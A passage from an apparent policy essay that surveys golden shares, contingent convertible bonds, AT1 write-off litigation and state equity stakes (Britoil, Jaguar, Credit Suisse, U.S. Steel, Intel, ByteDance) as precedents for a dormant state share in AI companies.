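A share price would be an odd trigger for a dormant state share anyway, because a dangerous technical advance might raise the price. But other triggers could be circular too. If a wave of resignations at an AI company counted as evidence of a crisis, employees who resigned because they expected a state takeover could cause one.

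### A laboratory test

As of 2018, every CoCo on the market had an accounting trigger, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, so there was no market evidence about price triggers. Davis, Korenok and Prescott (2013), in *An Experimental Analysis of Contingent Capital with Market-Price Triggers*, tested price triggers in a laboratory with 424 undergraduates in 34 sessions.

In each session, ten students traded an asset that represented a bank's shares. Its underlying value varied at random between $2 and $8 in laboratory money. Six traders could cash in the asset at this value and four at 60 cents less, which gave them a reason to trade. Each trader knew their own figure but not which group they were in. They had 110 seconds to trade in each round.

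Conversion was the right decision whenever the underlying value was below $5. In some sessions it raised the value of each share by $2, and in others it lowered it by $2. The study compared three ways to decide:

- Under a fixed trigger, conversion occurred automatically if the median price was below $5.
- In the regulator sessions, three more students saw the median price but not the underlying value, and earned $10 for a correct decision. The computer chose one of their decisions at random and applied it.
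- In the prediction-market sessions, traders could also buy and sell tickets that paid $1 if conversion occurred, and the regulators saw the ticket price.

The average price was within about 20 cents of the underlying value when conversion was impossible, but when it was possible, mistakes were common near the $5 threshold. If conversion raised the value of the shares, the fixed trigger gave the wrong result in 58% of rounds with an underlying value between $4.40 and $4.99. A share worth $4.80 would be worth $6.80 after conversion, so traders who expected conversion could bid the price above $5 and prevent it. If conversion lowered the value, the fixed trigger was wrong in 67% of rounds with an underlying value between $5.00 and $5.59, because traders who feared conversion could push the price below $5.

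Regulators did not clearly do better than the fixed trigger. When conversion raised the value of the shares, they were wrong in 34% of rounds just below the threshold and 50% just above it. When conversion lowered the value, they were wrong in 45% of rounds just above the threshold. Their errors also occurred over a wider range of values than the fixed trigger's. The prediction market reduced their errors somewhat, but many remained.

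In a later experiment, Davis and Prescott (2017) found that regulators generally made fewer mistakes than a fixed trigger when conversion hurt existing shareholders, but more when it helped them. Real officials would recognize some of the regulators' problems. When regulators could pay to wait for better information, they waited too often, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland. When they received private information about the underlying value in only some rounds, traders behaved as if regulators always had it, which made prices a worse guide in the rounds when they didn't.

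The laboratory market was much simpler than a real one. It contained no bonds, so it could not show whether bondholders would attack a bank's shares to force conversion. In the first experiment, errors were rare when the underlying value was far from $5, which suggests that a trigger works best in clear cases.

### Whether conversion can come early enough

Choi and Zhang consider CoCos a failed experiment for a different reason. They argue that extra capital can reassure people while a bank is merely weak, but does little once depositors are withdrawing their money, because the bank then needs cash and converting debt into shares brings in none. Before its collapse, Silicon Valley Bank had a Tier 1 capital ratio of 15.4%, compared with a median of 11.8% at other large US banks, and depositors still withdrew their money. A trigger can even make a run more likely by revealing which bank is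 in trouble.

Their remedy is to trigger conversion early, at the regulator's discretion, and possibly at several banks at once so that nobody can identify the weak one. They acknowledge that investors in healthy banks might sue, and that managers would have less reason to be careful if investors in competing banks shared the consequences. The proposal also conflicts with rules that require companies to disclose important information.

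An AI company could face a similar problem if the public learned that the state's share had become active, because customers, lenders and employees might leave just as the state took over. Secrecy could delay this, but it would make it harder for courts and the public to check whether the trigger had occurred.

There appears to be no well-documented case of a CoCo converting because its numerical trigger was reached before officials acted. At Banco Popular in 2017, the resolution authority wiped out the AT1 bonds when it arranged the sale to Santander. Officials also acted first in the two largest disputes over AT1 bonds, at Credit Suisse in Switzerland and Yes Bank in India. Numerical triggers may still have influenced how banks behaved, but in practice officials have decided when to convert or write down the bonds.

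### Credit Suisse

In March 2023, customers were withdrawing money from Credit Suisse faster than it could handle, and on 19 March the Swiss authorities announced that UBS, its larger rival, would take it over. Credit Suisse shareholders received one UBS share for every 22.48 they held, but holders of its AT1 bonds, which had a face value of about 16.5 billion Swiss francs, received nothing.

This reversed the usual order of losses. But these were write-down bonds, and their terms allowed the bank to cancel them after a "viability event". According to cdbf.ch's *The Federal Administrative Court rules that depreciation is contrary to the law* (2025), a legal commentary on the later court case, two clauses mattered. One applied if a write-off was needed to prevent the bank's insolvency, and the other if the bank received public support to improve its capital.

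On 19 March the government also gave FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, the power to order a write-off, by adding an article to an emergency ordinance it had issued on 16 March. FINMA ordered the write-off the same day, after Credit Suisse had stated in an email at 4:24 p.m. that the terms of the bonds did not allow one.

About 3,000 investors challenged the order in some 360 cases. On 1 October 2025 the Swiss Federal Administrative Court ruled for the investors in one of these cases and revoked the order. Its press release, *Unlawful write-off of AT1 capital instruments* (2025), gives the reasons.

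The court held that no viability event had occurred under the contract, because Credit Suisse still met its capital requirements and the public support had provided cash rather than capital. It also found no adequate basis for the write-off in legislation. Existing banking law was too vague to justify such a serious interference with property, and the new article was unconstitutional. The court's objections included that the government could not hand its emergency powers to FINMA but had to decide for itself whether the conditions for using them were met, and that the write-off amounted to an expropriation without full compensation.

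The commentary on cdbf.ch criticizes this reasoning as too formal. It argues that investors and depositors had lost confidence in Credit Suisse, and that this would eventually have destroyed the bank's capital, whatever its official ratio was on 19 March. UBS also needed protection before it would agree to the deal. The write-off provided about 16 billion francs of protection, and a government guarantee provided another 9 billion. If the government had nationalized the bank instead, it would probably still have needed to write off the bonds.

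Both arguments have some force. The court's distinction between cash and capital follows the contract closely, but it means a bank can be close to collapse without triggering a bond designed for that situation. If a trigger covers only the expected kind of failure, officials may have to choose between doing nothing and relying on a doubtful reading of the contract.

The ruling did not give investors their money back. The court has yet to decide whether to reverse the write-off, and it is unclear how anyone could restore bonds that UBS treated as cancelled when it agreed to the takeover. Investors might seek damages instead, but these could be far below the bonds' face value, since the bonds had traded at around 30% of face value before the rescue weekend.

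FINMA announced it would appeal to the Federal Supreme Court, Switzerland's highest court. The Federal Administrative Court then put the other cases on hold until that appeal is decided, according to its *Suspension of AT1 cases* (2025). The appeal was still pending on 22 October 2026, according to Bilanz's *Bundesgericht stützt Streichung der CS-Boni* (2026).

Other recent decisions have favoured the authorities. Feller and Frey (2026) explain in *Swiss Supreme Court dismisses another state liability claim after Credit Suisse–UBS merger* that the Federal Supreme Court upheld the use of emergency powers during the rescue when it dismissed a claim for damages against the state. *Bonuses for Former CS Executives Were Rightly Cut* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the court also upheld the cancellation or reduction of bonuses for the bank's top three levels of management. The lower court had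 ruled that the government could suspend these bonuses but not cancel them. Bilanz reports that the Supreme Court criticized this reading of the law as too narrow. That may help FINMA, although cancelling a manager's bonus raises different legal questions from cancelling an investor's bond.

Bondholders have also lost in the United States, where an appeals court in New York rejected a suit against Switzerland in July 2026 (Frank 2026, *CS-Übernahme*). An AI company with foreign investors could likewise face claims in several countries at once.

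### Yes Bank

India's dispute began in March 2020, when the authorities rescued Yes Bank, a large private lender. An administrator appointed by the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, wrote off AT1 bonds worth ₹8,415 crore (about ₹84 billion). Bondholders filed civil suits, constitutional petitions, and criminal and consumer complaints in courts across the country, according to Outlook Business' *Supreme Court Reserves Order on Yes Bank's ₹8,415 Cr AT-1 Bond Write-Down*.

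In January 2023 the Bombay High Court set the write-off aside, mainly because of its timing, as Panda explains in *YES Bank moves SC against Bombay HC ruling on AT1 bond write-off*. The bank had been reconstructed on 13 March 2020, and the court held that the administrator had no authority to write off the bonds after that date. It did not decide whether a write-off was justified in itself.

Yes Bank, the Reserve Bank of India and the central government appealed to the Supreme Court, which finished hearing arguments in February 2026. It had not ruled by late May, more than six years after the write-off, according to Angel One's *Yes Bank AT1 Bond Write-Off Reaches Supreme Court* (2026).

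The Swiss and Indian courts both objected to the authority behind the write-offs, but neither held that AT1 investors must always be repaid. The Swiss court found that the trigger had not occurred and that the government had delegated a power to FINMA without the authority to do so. The Indian court found that the right official had acted too late. Both problems could arise with a dormant state share if its terms did not make clear who decides that the trigger has occurred and when that person's authority ends.

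## Golden shares in the British privatizations

When British governments of the 1980s privatized a company, they often kept a lasting say over it through a single special share with a face value of £1. They wrote the share's powers into the company's articles of association, the rules that bind its shareholders and directors. These golden shares are the closest precedent for a dormant state share, because they gave a government control rights over a solvent company in which it might own nothing else. Bail-ins and CoCos, by contrast, are for companies in trouble.

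By December 1987 the government held special shares in 12 privatized companies, including British Telecom, British Gas, Jaguar and the airport company BAA, according to *Golden shares* (1987) in Hansard, the official record of Parliament. Other European governments kept similar rights, which Oxera's *Special rights of public authorities in privatised EU companies* (2005) describes as a common feature of the privatizations of the 1980s and 1990s.

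### Why ministers kept a share

In a 1987 letter published by the Margaret Thatcher Foundation, a minister distinguished between special shares meant to keep a company under British control permanently, for defence or strategic reasons, and those meant to protect a newly private company from takeover while it established itself. The minister put Amersham International, which made radioactive materials, in the second group. Jaguar also belonged in that group. According to Hansard (1986), the government sold the carmaker in August 1984 with a special share that protected it in its "formative years" and would lapse at the end of 1990.

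Most of the golden shares had similar terms, which a minister summarized in a written answer in Hansard (1996). The articles limited any one person or group to 15% of the company's shares, and the board could remove the voting rights from any shares above that limit. The government could redeem its share at face value at any time. The company could not change either rule without the minister's written consent. A few companies, mainly in defence, had further rules on the nationality of the chief executive and other directors, the sale of important assets, or total foreign ownership.

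The 15% limit on shareholdings was effective mainly because removing it required the government's consent. Shareholders can normally rewrite a British company's articles with a 75% majority, so a bidder with enough support could otherwise have abolished the limit.

BAA's share also gave the government a veto over assets. The company's articles, which the European Court of Justice set out in full in *Kommission der Europäischen Gemeinschaften gegen Vereinigtes Königreich Grossbritannien und Nordirland* (2003), required the minister's consent before BAA could wind itself up, dispose of certain airports or give up control of a subsidiary that owned one. The minister could attend and speak at shareholders' meetings but not vote. If BAA were wound up, the government would get its £1 back before other shareholders received anything, but would have no further claim.

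All these were standing vetoes, which applied from the first day and needed no event to activate them.

### Britoil's majority in waiting

In 1982 the government was preparing to sell 51% of Britoil, which would take over the oil fields of the state-owned British National Oil Corporation. MPs feared that foreign companies would end up owning North Sea oil. In a debate recorded in Hansard's *Memorandum and articles of association*, Nigel Lawson, then the energy secretary, told them that the government's special share would prevent any unacceptable change of control. He called its powers "passive" because outside events had to trigger them. The Earl of Mansfield, another minister, told the House of Lords that the safeguards would operate only long enough to prevent a change in control and would otherwise "remain dormant" (Hansard, 1982).

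Article 71 of Britoil's articles of association contained two triggers. The first was the minister's opinion that there were "reasonable grounds" for believing that someone was trying to gain control of the board. The second was someone making a formal offer for more than half of the company's shares, or gaining control of that many. Once the second occurred, the government could call a shareholders' meeting and use its one share to outvote all the others combined on any resolution, as Lawson confirmed in Hansard (1988).

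Even with this majority, the government could not pass a resolution dictating where Britoil drilled. The company's articles left the management of the business to the directors "to the exclusion of the company in general meeting", though the government could replace those directors.

Opposition MPs found several weaknesses in 1982. Merlyn Rees pointed out that a bidder could buy a large block of shares in an early-morning raid before officials had any grounds for suspicion. Gordon Wilson objected to the word "reasonable" and thought absolute discretion would have been safer. The word would let a bidder challenge the minister in court, he argued, and judges might not accept the national interest as a reasonable ground for blocking a European company. Dick Douglas complained that the government would have "all the power without much of the responsibility", since it could outvote the people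 whose money was at risk. He added that a future Labour government might copy the idea and take golden shares in the country's 100 largest companies.

Wilson's remedy of removing the word "reasonable" would have made the share easier to use, but European judges later treated court review as one of the conditions that made such shares lawful.

| Term | Typical golden share (Jaguar) | Britoil's share |
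|---|---|---|
| Holder | A minister | A minister |
| Trigger | None; the veto always applied | A suspected attempt to control the board, or an offer for or control of more than half the shares |
| Determiner | None needed; the company had to ask for consent | The minister for the first trigger, on reasonable grounds; the second was a matter of public fact |
| Powers gained | Veto over changes to the 15% limit | For the second trigger, a majority on any shareholder vote and the right to call a meeting |
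| Price and duration | £1, kept at the sale; lapsed at the end of 1990 | £1, kept at the sale; no end date, but the minister could redeem it |

A golden share's nominal value of £1 understates its cost. Investors will probably pay less for shares in a company they know nobody can take over, so the government presumably bore some of the cost by raising less from the sale.

### BP's bid for Britoil

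The government's golden share in Britoil was tested in December 1987, when BP, which already held just under 30% of the company, launched a bid that valued it at £2.27 billion. Atlantic Richfield, an American oil company, was also buying shares and said it might bid as a friendly alternative. The Takeover Panel, which oversees British takeovers, cleared BP's bid. It was the first time the panel had considered a company with a golden share, according to The Press' *B.P. bid rejected* (1987). Hours later the Treasury said the government intended to use the share to stop any bidder from gaining control of Britoil's board.

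BP carried on regardless, and by 1 February 1988 Atlantic Richfield had agreed to sell BP its stake, which would bring BP's holding to nearly 54%. Lawson, by then chancellor, reminded MPs that he had promised only to stop "unacceptable" changes of control, and said that whether BP was acceptable would depend on talks with the company (Hansard, 1988).

Lawson announced a deal on 23 February, when BP held about 80% of Britoil. The government would not use its golden share as long as BP kept the promises listed in 32 paragraphs of its letter. The government and BP would jointly choose a new Britoil chairman with no previous links to BP, and would agree on most of the other non-executive directors. BP would nominate the chief executive and the executive directors. Lawson said the government could still remove the entire board if BP broke its promises (Hansard 1988).

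John Smith, for the opposition, called the deal a "pathetic exercise in window dressing" and accused Lawson of abandoning Britoil's independence. Lawson replied that the share had kept the company independent for five years and had secured valuable undertakings. His first claim is hard to check because nobody knows who would have bid for Britoil without the share. The second is easier to check because the government reported on the undertakings in July 1990, when it redeemed the share, and Hansard (1990) gives both its account and the opposition's.

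| BP's promise | The government's account in 1990 | The critics' reply |
|---|---|---|
| At least 5% more recoverable oil from Britoil's fields | Reserves up by 24.5% | None recorded |
| Exploration spending of £300–325 million a year by 1990 | BP expected to spend £310 million and drill 87 wells | Some of the wells were in areas that BP had since sold |
| No fall in total staff in Aberdeen and Glasgow because of the takeover | About 500 more jobs | 970 redundancies, which unions said made room for staff from London |

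McGregor reports in the Herald, a Scottish newspaper, that Parliament's Energy Committee accepted that BP had kept to the letter of the jobs promise, but was not convinced that the company had acted "fully in accord with the spirit". The committee recommended that the government keep the share for the time being. Ministers disagreed, as they were satisfied that the promises covered the period up to 1990, and said that BP should afterwards be as free as any other oil company in the North Sea.

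BP beat the target for reserves almost fivefold, which may mean the government had asked for little. The sanction, replacing the whole board, would have been an extreme response to a dispute about a few hundred redundancies, so BP had little reason to fear that the government would use the share over anything minor. The government could not sell the share to BP, because only a minister or the Treasury Solicitor, the government's lawyer, could hold it, according to Hansard (1990).

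Parliament had approved a share to preserve a company's independence, and ministers exchanged it for jobs and exploration. The outcome may still have been good for Scotland, and a complete refusal would have left BP owning most of a company whose board it could not choose. But a government with a dormant share in an AI company could make a similar exchange, giving up a share it obtained to prevent accidents in return for a new data centre.

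### Jaguar and the approaching expiry date

In October 1989 General Motors and Ford were both building stakes in Jaguar, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Britain to Drop Rule That Bars Sale of Jaguar*. The special share still had 14 months to run. On 31 October Nicholas Ridley, the trade and industry secretary, told the Commons that he would consent to removing the 15% limit if 75% of Jaguar's shareholders voted for it. He said uncertainty about what he would do was distorting everyone's decisions, and he wanted to end it. Hansard (1989) also records that he informed Jaguar's management in advance but did not consult it.

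Opposition MPs asked why Ridley had not demanded promises about jobs and research first, as Lawson had done with BP. Ridley said demanding promises would be wrong, because such decisions belonged to the board and the shareholders. He also thought it would be impossible, because the share would soon expire and he would then have no way to enforce the promises.

His second reason is more persuasive than it might appear. A bidder could have waited until January 1991, so the government could bargain only with the threat of a 14-month delay. Bryan Gould, the opposition spokesman, nevertheless thought that Ridley had given up bargaining power, and even a delay can hurt a bidder with a rival. Britoil's share had no end date, which probably helped Lawson to get more.

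Ford offered $2.38 billion for Jaguar. General Motors declined to bid and said Ford's price "could not be justified", according to Honest John's *Ford to Buy Jaguar for $2.38 Billion* (1989). Jaguar shareholders approved the takeover on 1 December, according to *1990*, a short history of the company's year.

So within two years ministers of the same party had given up one golden share in exchange for promises and waived another on principle. Jack, in *How Level a Playing Field Does Company Law Provide*, found this typical, writing that in takeovers the government had "more often waived than exercised" its golden shares. But takeover battles are a biased sample, because they leave out the bids that a 15% limit discouraged.

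### The shares that remain

The government has kept its special shares longest where the reason for them was defence. It still holds them in Rolls-Royce, which makes aircraft engines and the reactors for Britain's nuclear submarines, and in BAE Systems, the successor to British Aerospace. Both companies' articles limit any single foreign shareholder to 15%, and BAE's also require a British chief executive and a majority of British directors. The government also holds a special share in NATS, the air traffic control company, but needs it less because it also owns 49% of the ordinary shares.

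Ministers have loosened these terms when the terms became a burden. British Aerospace first asked the government to raise its limit on total foreign ownership in 1985. Ridley raised both that limit and Rolls-Royce's in August 1989, after an agreement with the European Commission (Hansard, 1989). A four-year wait for such a change would seriously harm a company that depends on foreign capital, as many AI developers do.

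### The European court's test

European law eventually limited these shares. The EU treaties prohibit restrictions on the movement of capital between member states, including rules that stop investors from buying shares or influencing a company. In June 2002 the European Court of Justice ruled on golden shares in Portugal, France and Belgium, and said when a government could justify them. The test, quoted in European Sources Online's *European Court of Justice rules on 'golden shares'* (2002), is that the rules must serve a general or strategic interest and rest on precise criteria that investors know in advance. Courts must also be able to review their use, and there must be no less restrictive alternative.

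The European Court of Justice upheld the Belgian government's golden shares in Distrigaz, a gas company, and in a pipeline company. The European Commission, which brought the case, had argued that the Belgian rules lacked precise and objective criteria. But the powers were narrow, as Wilmer, Cutler & Pickering's *EU Corporate Law Developments Newsletter* (2002) explains. The companies had to notify the government before they transferred or changed strategic energy infrastructure, and the government could object. It also had two representatives on the board, who could propose annulling decisions that went against national energy policy. They had to act within tight time limits, and the companies could go to court. The government could not stop anyone from buying the companies' shares.

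France lost its case over its golden share in the oil company Elf-Aquitaine, which required investors to obtain a minister's approval before their stakes passed certain limits, according to the European Court of Justice's summary of the cases. France and Belgium both wanted to protect energy supplies, but they used different methods. Belgium reacted to specific transactions, while France required permission in advance and gave investors little idea of how to get it.

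Spain lost in May 2003 for similar reasons. It required state approval for mergers, break-ups and other major decisions at several privatized companies. The court accepted that a state could protect supplies of oil, electricity and telecommunications in a crisis, but not that a tobacco company or an ordinary commercial bank needed the same protection. Even for the oil, electricity and telecommunications companies, officials had too much discretion. Investors could challenge decisions in court, but the law contained no criteria precise enough for a judge to apply. The rules were due to expire after ten years, but this did not change the outcome, according to the European Court of Justice's *The Court finds against the Spanish and United Kingdom rules* (2003).

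Britain lost its case over BAA on the same day, but the court never applied the test to BAA's share, because the British government had declined to argue that the share served the public interest. The government argued that the share needed no justification, because companies often issue different classes of shares and BAA's articles were a matter of private law. The Commission answered that the share was not the product of ordinary company law, since a minister had approved the articles under the act that privatized the airports. The court rejected the British argument. It is unclear whether a better defence would have saved the veto on airport sales. The 15% limit on shareholdings would have been harder to defend, because it applied even to investors who posed no danger.

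The Independent's *Court orders Government to abandon golden share in BAA* reported that golden shares in 24 other British companies were now at risk. Davies, however, thought the Commission was unlikely to pursue defence companies such as Rolls-Royce and BAE Systems.

These rulings no longer bind the British government, because Britain has left the EU, but they still apply to member states. A French or German government that wanted a dormant state share in an AI company would have a stronger legal case for a power to block named transactions, such as the transfer of a particular model abroad, than for a general right to approve major decisions. It could not avoid the test just by putting the power in the company's articles. A trigger such as "serious risk to the public" might also fail the requirement for precise criteria unless the law defined the term.

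### Screening takeovers by law, and the Royal Mail share

Interest in golden shares revived when Cobham, owned by American private equity, bid for Ultra, a British defence supplier. The Financial Times' *Golden shares* reports that the Commons defence committee wanted the government to hold such shares across the defence industry again.

The National Security and Investment Act 2021, which came into force in January 2022, gave ministers much of the same protection without a golden share. They can examine the purchase of a stake in any company if it might endanger national security, then impose conditions, block the deal or undo it. In 17 sensitive fields, including artificial intelligence, investors must notify the government before they acquire more than 25% of a company. The act also covers purchases of assets, including valuable ideas and information, so it could apply to the sale of an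 AI model.

A golden share binds only the company that issued it, and the government needs an opportunity to obtain one. The act covers companies that the state never owned, and Parliament can amend it without shareholders' consent. However, it applies only when there is an acquisition, so if a company builds something dangerous while its owners stay the same, the act gives ministers no say in what the company does next. Ministers also cannot use the act simply to protect jobs or a public service.

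That last gap helps explain why the government agreed a new golden share in December 2024. EP Group, owned by the Czech businessman Daniel Křetínský, was buying the parent company of Royal Mail, the postal service the government had sold between 2013 and 2015. The government reviewed the takeover under the 2021 act and negotiated with EP Group over the future of the service. Under the agreement, Royal Mail needs government approval for major changes to its ownership, or to move its headquarters or tax residence abroad.

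The government gave up its golden share in Britoil in exchange for promises. It had no share in Royal Mail but obtained one, along with promises, because the buyer wanted the deal to go ahead. The state can therefore acquire a golden share in a company that is already private when the company or its buyer needs something from the government. The US government obtained its share in U.S. Steel in 2025 in much the same way. But the Royal Mail share is a traditional standing veto, and it would not give the government any additional power after an accident or a collapse in the postal service.

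## Special shares and equity stakes held by China and the United States

China and the United States have both obtained special rights in companies that they never owned. China usually buys a tiny stake that comes with a board seat. The US government has used a wider range of instruments, including a golden share in U.S. Steel and a warrant (an option to buy new shares at a fixed price) in the chipmaker Intel. It can use the warrant only if Intel gives up majority ownership of its chip-making business. The warrant is a contingent right that a state already holds, although it would bring the government money more than control.

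### China's special management shares

In 2013, the Chinese Communist Party endorsed trials of "special management shares" for state media groups that had become companies. Rules on online news extended the idea to internet companies in 2017. Typically, a state-backed fund buys about 1% of the subsidiary that holds a company's Chinese licences and appoints one of that subsidiary's directors.

The best-known case is ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. In April 2021 an investment vehicle backed by several state bodies, including a fund linked to China's internet regulator, bought 1% of ByteDance's main Beijing subsidiary and appointed one of its three directors. The subsidiary holds licences for ByteDance's Chinese services, such as the video app Douyin. TikTok has said that the stake was necessary for a Chinese news licence and gives the state no role in TikTok or in ByteDance's parent company,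 which is incorporated in the Cayman Islands.

The other two directors can outvote the state's director, so the seat alone does not give the state control. The share gives the state more power if the subsidiary's articles add veto rights. Weibo, a social media company, sold a similar 1% stake in its Beijing subsidiary in 2020 for about 10.7 million yuan. It told investors that the state's director could veto some decisions about content and future fundraising.

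Most of what outsiders know about these shares comes from company filings and press reports, neither of which shows how often a state director has blocked anything. The shares' effect is also hard to measure because the internet regulator can already fine companies, withhold licences and order apps to remove material, and many stakes date from 2020 to 2023, when Beijing was tightening its control of technology companies in other ways. A company that became more cautious after selling a stake might have done so mainly for these other reasons.

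Having a director on the board benefits the state because the director receives board papers and hears about plans before the public does. A dormant state share would not provide this information unless its terms included a right to it.

American politicians have viewed these shares with suspicion. Techdirt's *Corporate Deal Making Made Easy* describes an earlier proposal to keep companies with a "Chinese golden share" off American stock exchanges, and contrasts it with the golden share the US government later took in U.S. Steel.

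### The U.S. Steel golden share

Nippon Steel, a Japanese company, offered nearly $15 billion for U.S. Steel in late 2023. President Biden prohibited the takeover in January 2025. In an order of 13 June 2025, President Trump offered to lift the prohibition if the companies signed a national security agreement with the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign takeovers. The companies completed the deal on 18 June (Friedman, McAllister and colleagues, 2025, *Nippon Steel and U.S. Steel Announce Finalized Merger Agreement*). As with Royal Mail, the government could bargain for a golden share because the buyer needed its approval.

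The law firm Weil points out that the security agreement is not public, so U.S. Steel's charter (the American equivalent of articles of association) and the companies' announcement are the main guides to the share. Between them, they require consent for the following:

- changing the name "United States Steel Corporation"
- moving the headquarters from Pittsburgh
- moving the company's legal home out of the United States
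- cutting the investment that Nippon Steel promised, about $11 billion by 2028
- moving production or jobs abroad
- closing or idling American plants before certain dates
- buying competing American businesses
- some decisions about trade, labour and foreign suppliers

Fortune (2025) reported that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, published a similar list on social media before the deal closed. Some of these items have little to do with national security in the usual sense. For example, changing the company's name would not reduce the country's steel supply.

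The government also appoints one director. The share gives it control but no ordinary economic interest. Lutnick called the share perpetual, although its protection for individual plants expires.

US Steel's June 2025 charter is unusual because it gives the vetoes to a named person. While Donald Trump is president, the company needs "the written consent of Donald J. Trump or President Trump's Designee". At any other time it needs the consent of the Treasury and Commerce departments. The White House said the share belonged to "whoever the president is", but Spotlight PA (2025) notes that the clause names only Trump. The Deep Dive's *US Steel Charter Gives Trump Personal Veto Power, Not Government ‘Golden Share’* concludes that this was a personal veto, not a traditional golden share.

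A later president could direct the two departments but would have to act through officials with their own procedures and lawyers, while Trump can sign or refuse himself. The practical difference may be small, but a well-drafted state share would still name an office rather than a person.

In June the vetoes and the share also seem to have been separate. A lawyer quoted by S&P Global expected the share to involve no equity and to serve only as "the hook to get the director". By November the company had adopted its sixth restated charter. *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation* (Trump, 2025) cites the same part of that charter for both the vetoes and the right to elect a director, which suggests that the company had moved the vetoes into the terms of the share.

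The letter says Trump holds the share. It delegates the consent powers to William Kimmitt, an under secretary of commerce, and appoints David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer, to the board. Both men keep these roles as long as they remain government employees, unless Trump decides otherwise. The companies had described the seat as one for an "independent director". Shapiro may be independent of Nippon Steel, but he works mainly for the government that appointed him.

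### Granite City and the union talks

The first known dispute over the share came within three months. In early September 2025, U.S. Steel told about 800 workers at Granite City Works in Illinois that the plant would stop processing steel slabs that autumn. The company planned to keep paying them and did not call the decision a closure. The takeover terms reportedly protected the plant until 2027.

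According to press reports, Lutnick called the company's chief executive and warned that Trump would use the golden share to stop the plan. On 19 September U.S. Steel reversed its decision and said it would keep supplying slabs to the plant. In December it announced it would restart a blast furnace there, citing customer demand.

The dispute arose because the wording left unclear whether a plant with a full payroll but no slabs to process was idle. A judge might have had to decide, but the company gave way before anyone went to court. The government did not need to win the argument, since the company had just spent 18 months seeking its approval and would need its goodwill again.

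The studies of bank loans left open whether a state with no loan to recall could get its way by threat alone. At Granite City, the government did so with a telephone call. This makes a control-only share more useful to a government but harder for others to monitor, because a successful threat leaves no formal decision for a court to review.

A second test came in 2026, when U.S. Steel and its competitor Cleveland-Cliffs were negotiating new contracts with the United Steelworkers union. Portside's *United Steelworker Talks Test Reach of Trump ‘Golden Share’ Deal* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg Law article, describes the security agreement as a complication for both companies. Normally a steelmaker can warn that high wages will force it to close plants. That warning is weaker if the company needs the president's permission to close them, but then the president has to take a side. Noah (2026),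 in *How Steelworkers Might Shape the Midterm Elections*, argued that the share put Trump "in a bind" for a similar reason shortly before an election.

A dormant share would spare a government most of these disputes, because the government would have no say in everyday business until the trigger occurred. Officials would then have to use the share without any practice.

### Intel's warrant

The CHIPS Act of 2022 offered subsidies to companies that built chip factories in the United States, and Intel was due to receive billions of dollars in grants. In August 2025 the Department of Commerce agreed to pay $8.87 billion of this money in return for shares. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing for investors, sets out the terms.

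| Part of the deal | Shares | Price per share | What releases them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remaining CHIPS Act grants | 274.6 million | $20.74 | Payment of $5.70 billion |
| Secure Enclave, a programme to make chips for the government | 158.7 million, in escrow | $20.00 | Payments of up to $3.17 billion as Intel meets the programme's terms |
| Warrant | Up to 240.5 million | $20.00 | Intel ceases to own at least 51% of its foundry business |

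The first two parts total 433.3 million shares, or 9.9% of Intel. Klaassen (2026), in *The Invisible Hand Wasn’t Meant to Be Held by the State*, notes that this stake made the U.S. government the company's largest shareholder.

A foundry makes chips, often to other companies' designs. The government presumably wanted Intel to keep making chips rather than sell its factories and concentrate on design. The warrant discourages a sale by making it expensive for shareholders. In July 2026 the government's stake was worth $42 billion, according to Fortune (2026), which implies a price of about $97 a share. If Intel had lost its majority in the foundry business at that price, the government could have paid $4.8 billion for 240.5 million shares worth about $23 billion. Other shareholders would have borne most of the $18 billion difference, because each of their shares would have represented a smaller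 part of the company.

The size of the penalty depends on Intel's share price, not on how much harm a sale would do to the country. The shares traded not far above $20 when the parties signed, and the penalty has since grown many times over, although its trigger has not changed.

The warrant expires five years after the deal closed, so from around September 2030 Intel can sell the business without this penalty. The government does not have to pay the $4.8 billion to exercise the warrant, because the filing allows a cashless exercise, in which the holder receives fewer shares instead of paying.

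The warrant would not give the government much more control, because the Department of Commerce must vote all its shares as Intel's board recommends. This applies to "any shares of common stock held by it", which would include those it bought with the warrant. The department need not vote in a way that breaks the law, and it may vote as it likes on three kinds of proposal:

- an action that would violate the share agreement or the warrant
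- an attempt to end or seriously damage Intel's relationship with the government
- anything that would seriously impair Intel's ability to meet its obligations under the deal

A sale of the foundry business might come under the second exception. Otherwise the government's shares strengthen the existing board. If every shareholder votes, a proposal that the board opposes needs half of all the votes, or more than 55% of the shares the government doesn't own. If the government exercised the warrant in full, its stake would rise to about 14.6%, and opponents of the board would need more than 58% of the rest.

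According to Intel's press release on Business Wire, the government's ownership is passive, with no board seat and no governance or information rights. The lack of information rights matters little for this trigger, since Intel could hardly sell half of its foundry business in secret, but it would matter a good deal if the trigger were a discovery inside a laboratory.

Intel also warned its investors about risks that would apply to an AI company. Courts or Congress might decide that the deal was unauthorized. The Department of Commerce can amend the agreement on its own to comply with future federal law, and Intel might not be able to enforce the agreement against the government. Intel earned 76% of its revenue outside the United States in 2024, and other countries might impose restrictions on a company with the US government as a major shareholder.

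The three arrangements differ most in their triggers and in what the state can do.

| Term | ByteDance's Beijing unit | U.S. Steel | Intel's warrant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holder | A state-backed investment vehicle | President Trump; later, the Treasury and Commerce departments | The Department of Commerce |
| Trigger | None | None; the company must ask before it takes a listed decision | Intel's stake in its foundry business falls below 51% |
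| Determiner | None needed | None for the right itself, though someone must decide what counts as idling | Nobody named; ownership is a checkable fact |
| Powers gained | One of three board seats | Vetoes and one board seat | The right to buy shares, with votes mostly pledged to the board |
| Price and duration | The price of a 1% stake; no known end date | Approval of the takeover; perpetual, with earlier limits for plants | Part of the bargain over grants; five years |

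The U.S. government already holds a right that takes effect only when triggered and, under a separate instrument, a right to control what a company does. A dormant state share would have to combine the two.

### How many stakes the US government holds

By 23 October 2026, the second Trump administration had acquired or agreed to acquire stakes in 40 companies, according to *Trump Equity Portfolio Hits 40* (DeHaven, 2026), a post for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes the policy. Cato had counted 34 three weeks earlier (DeHaven and Smitson, 2026, *Trump Administration's Equity Portfolio Reaches 34 Deals*) and roughly 20 in June.

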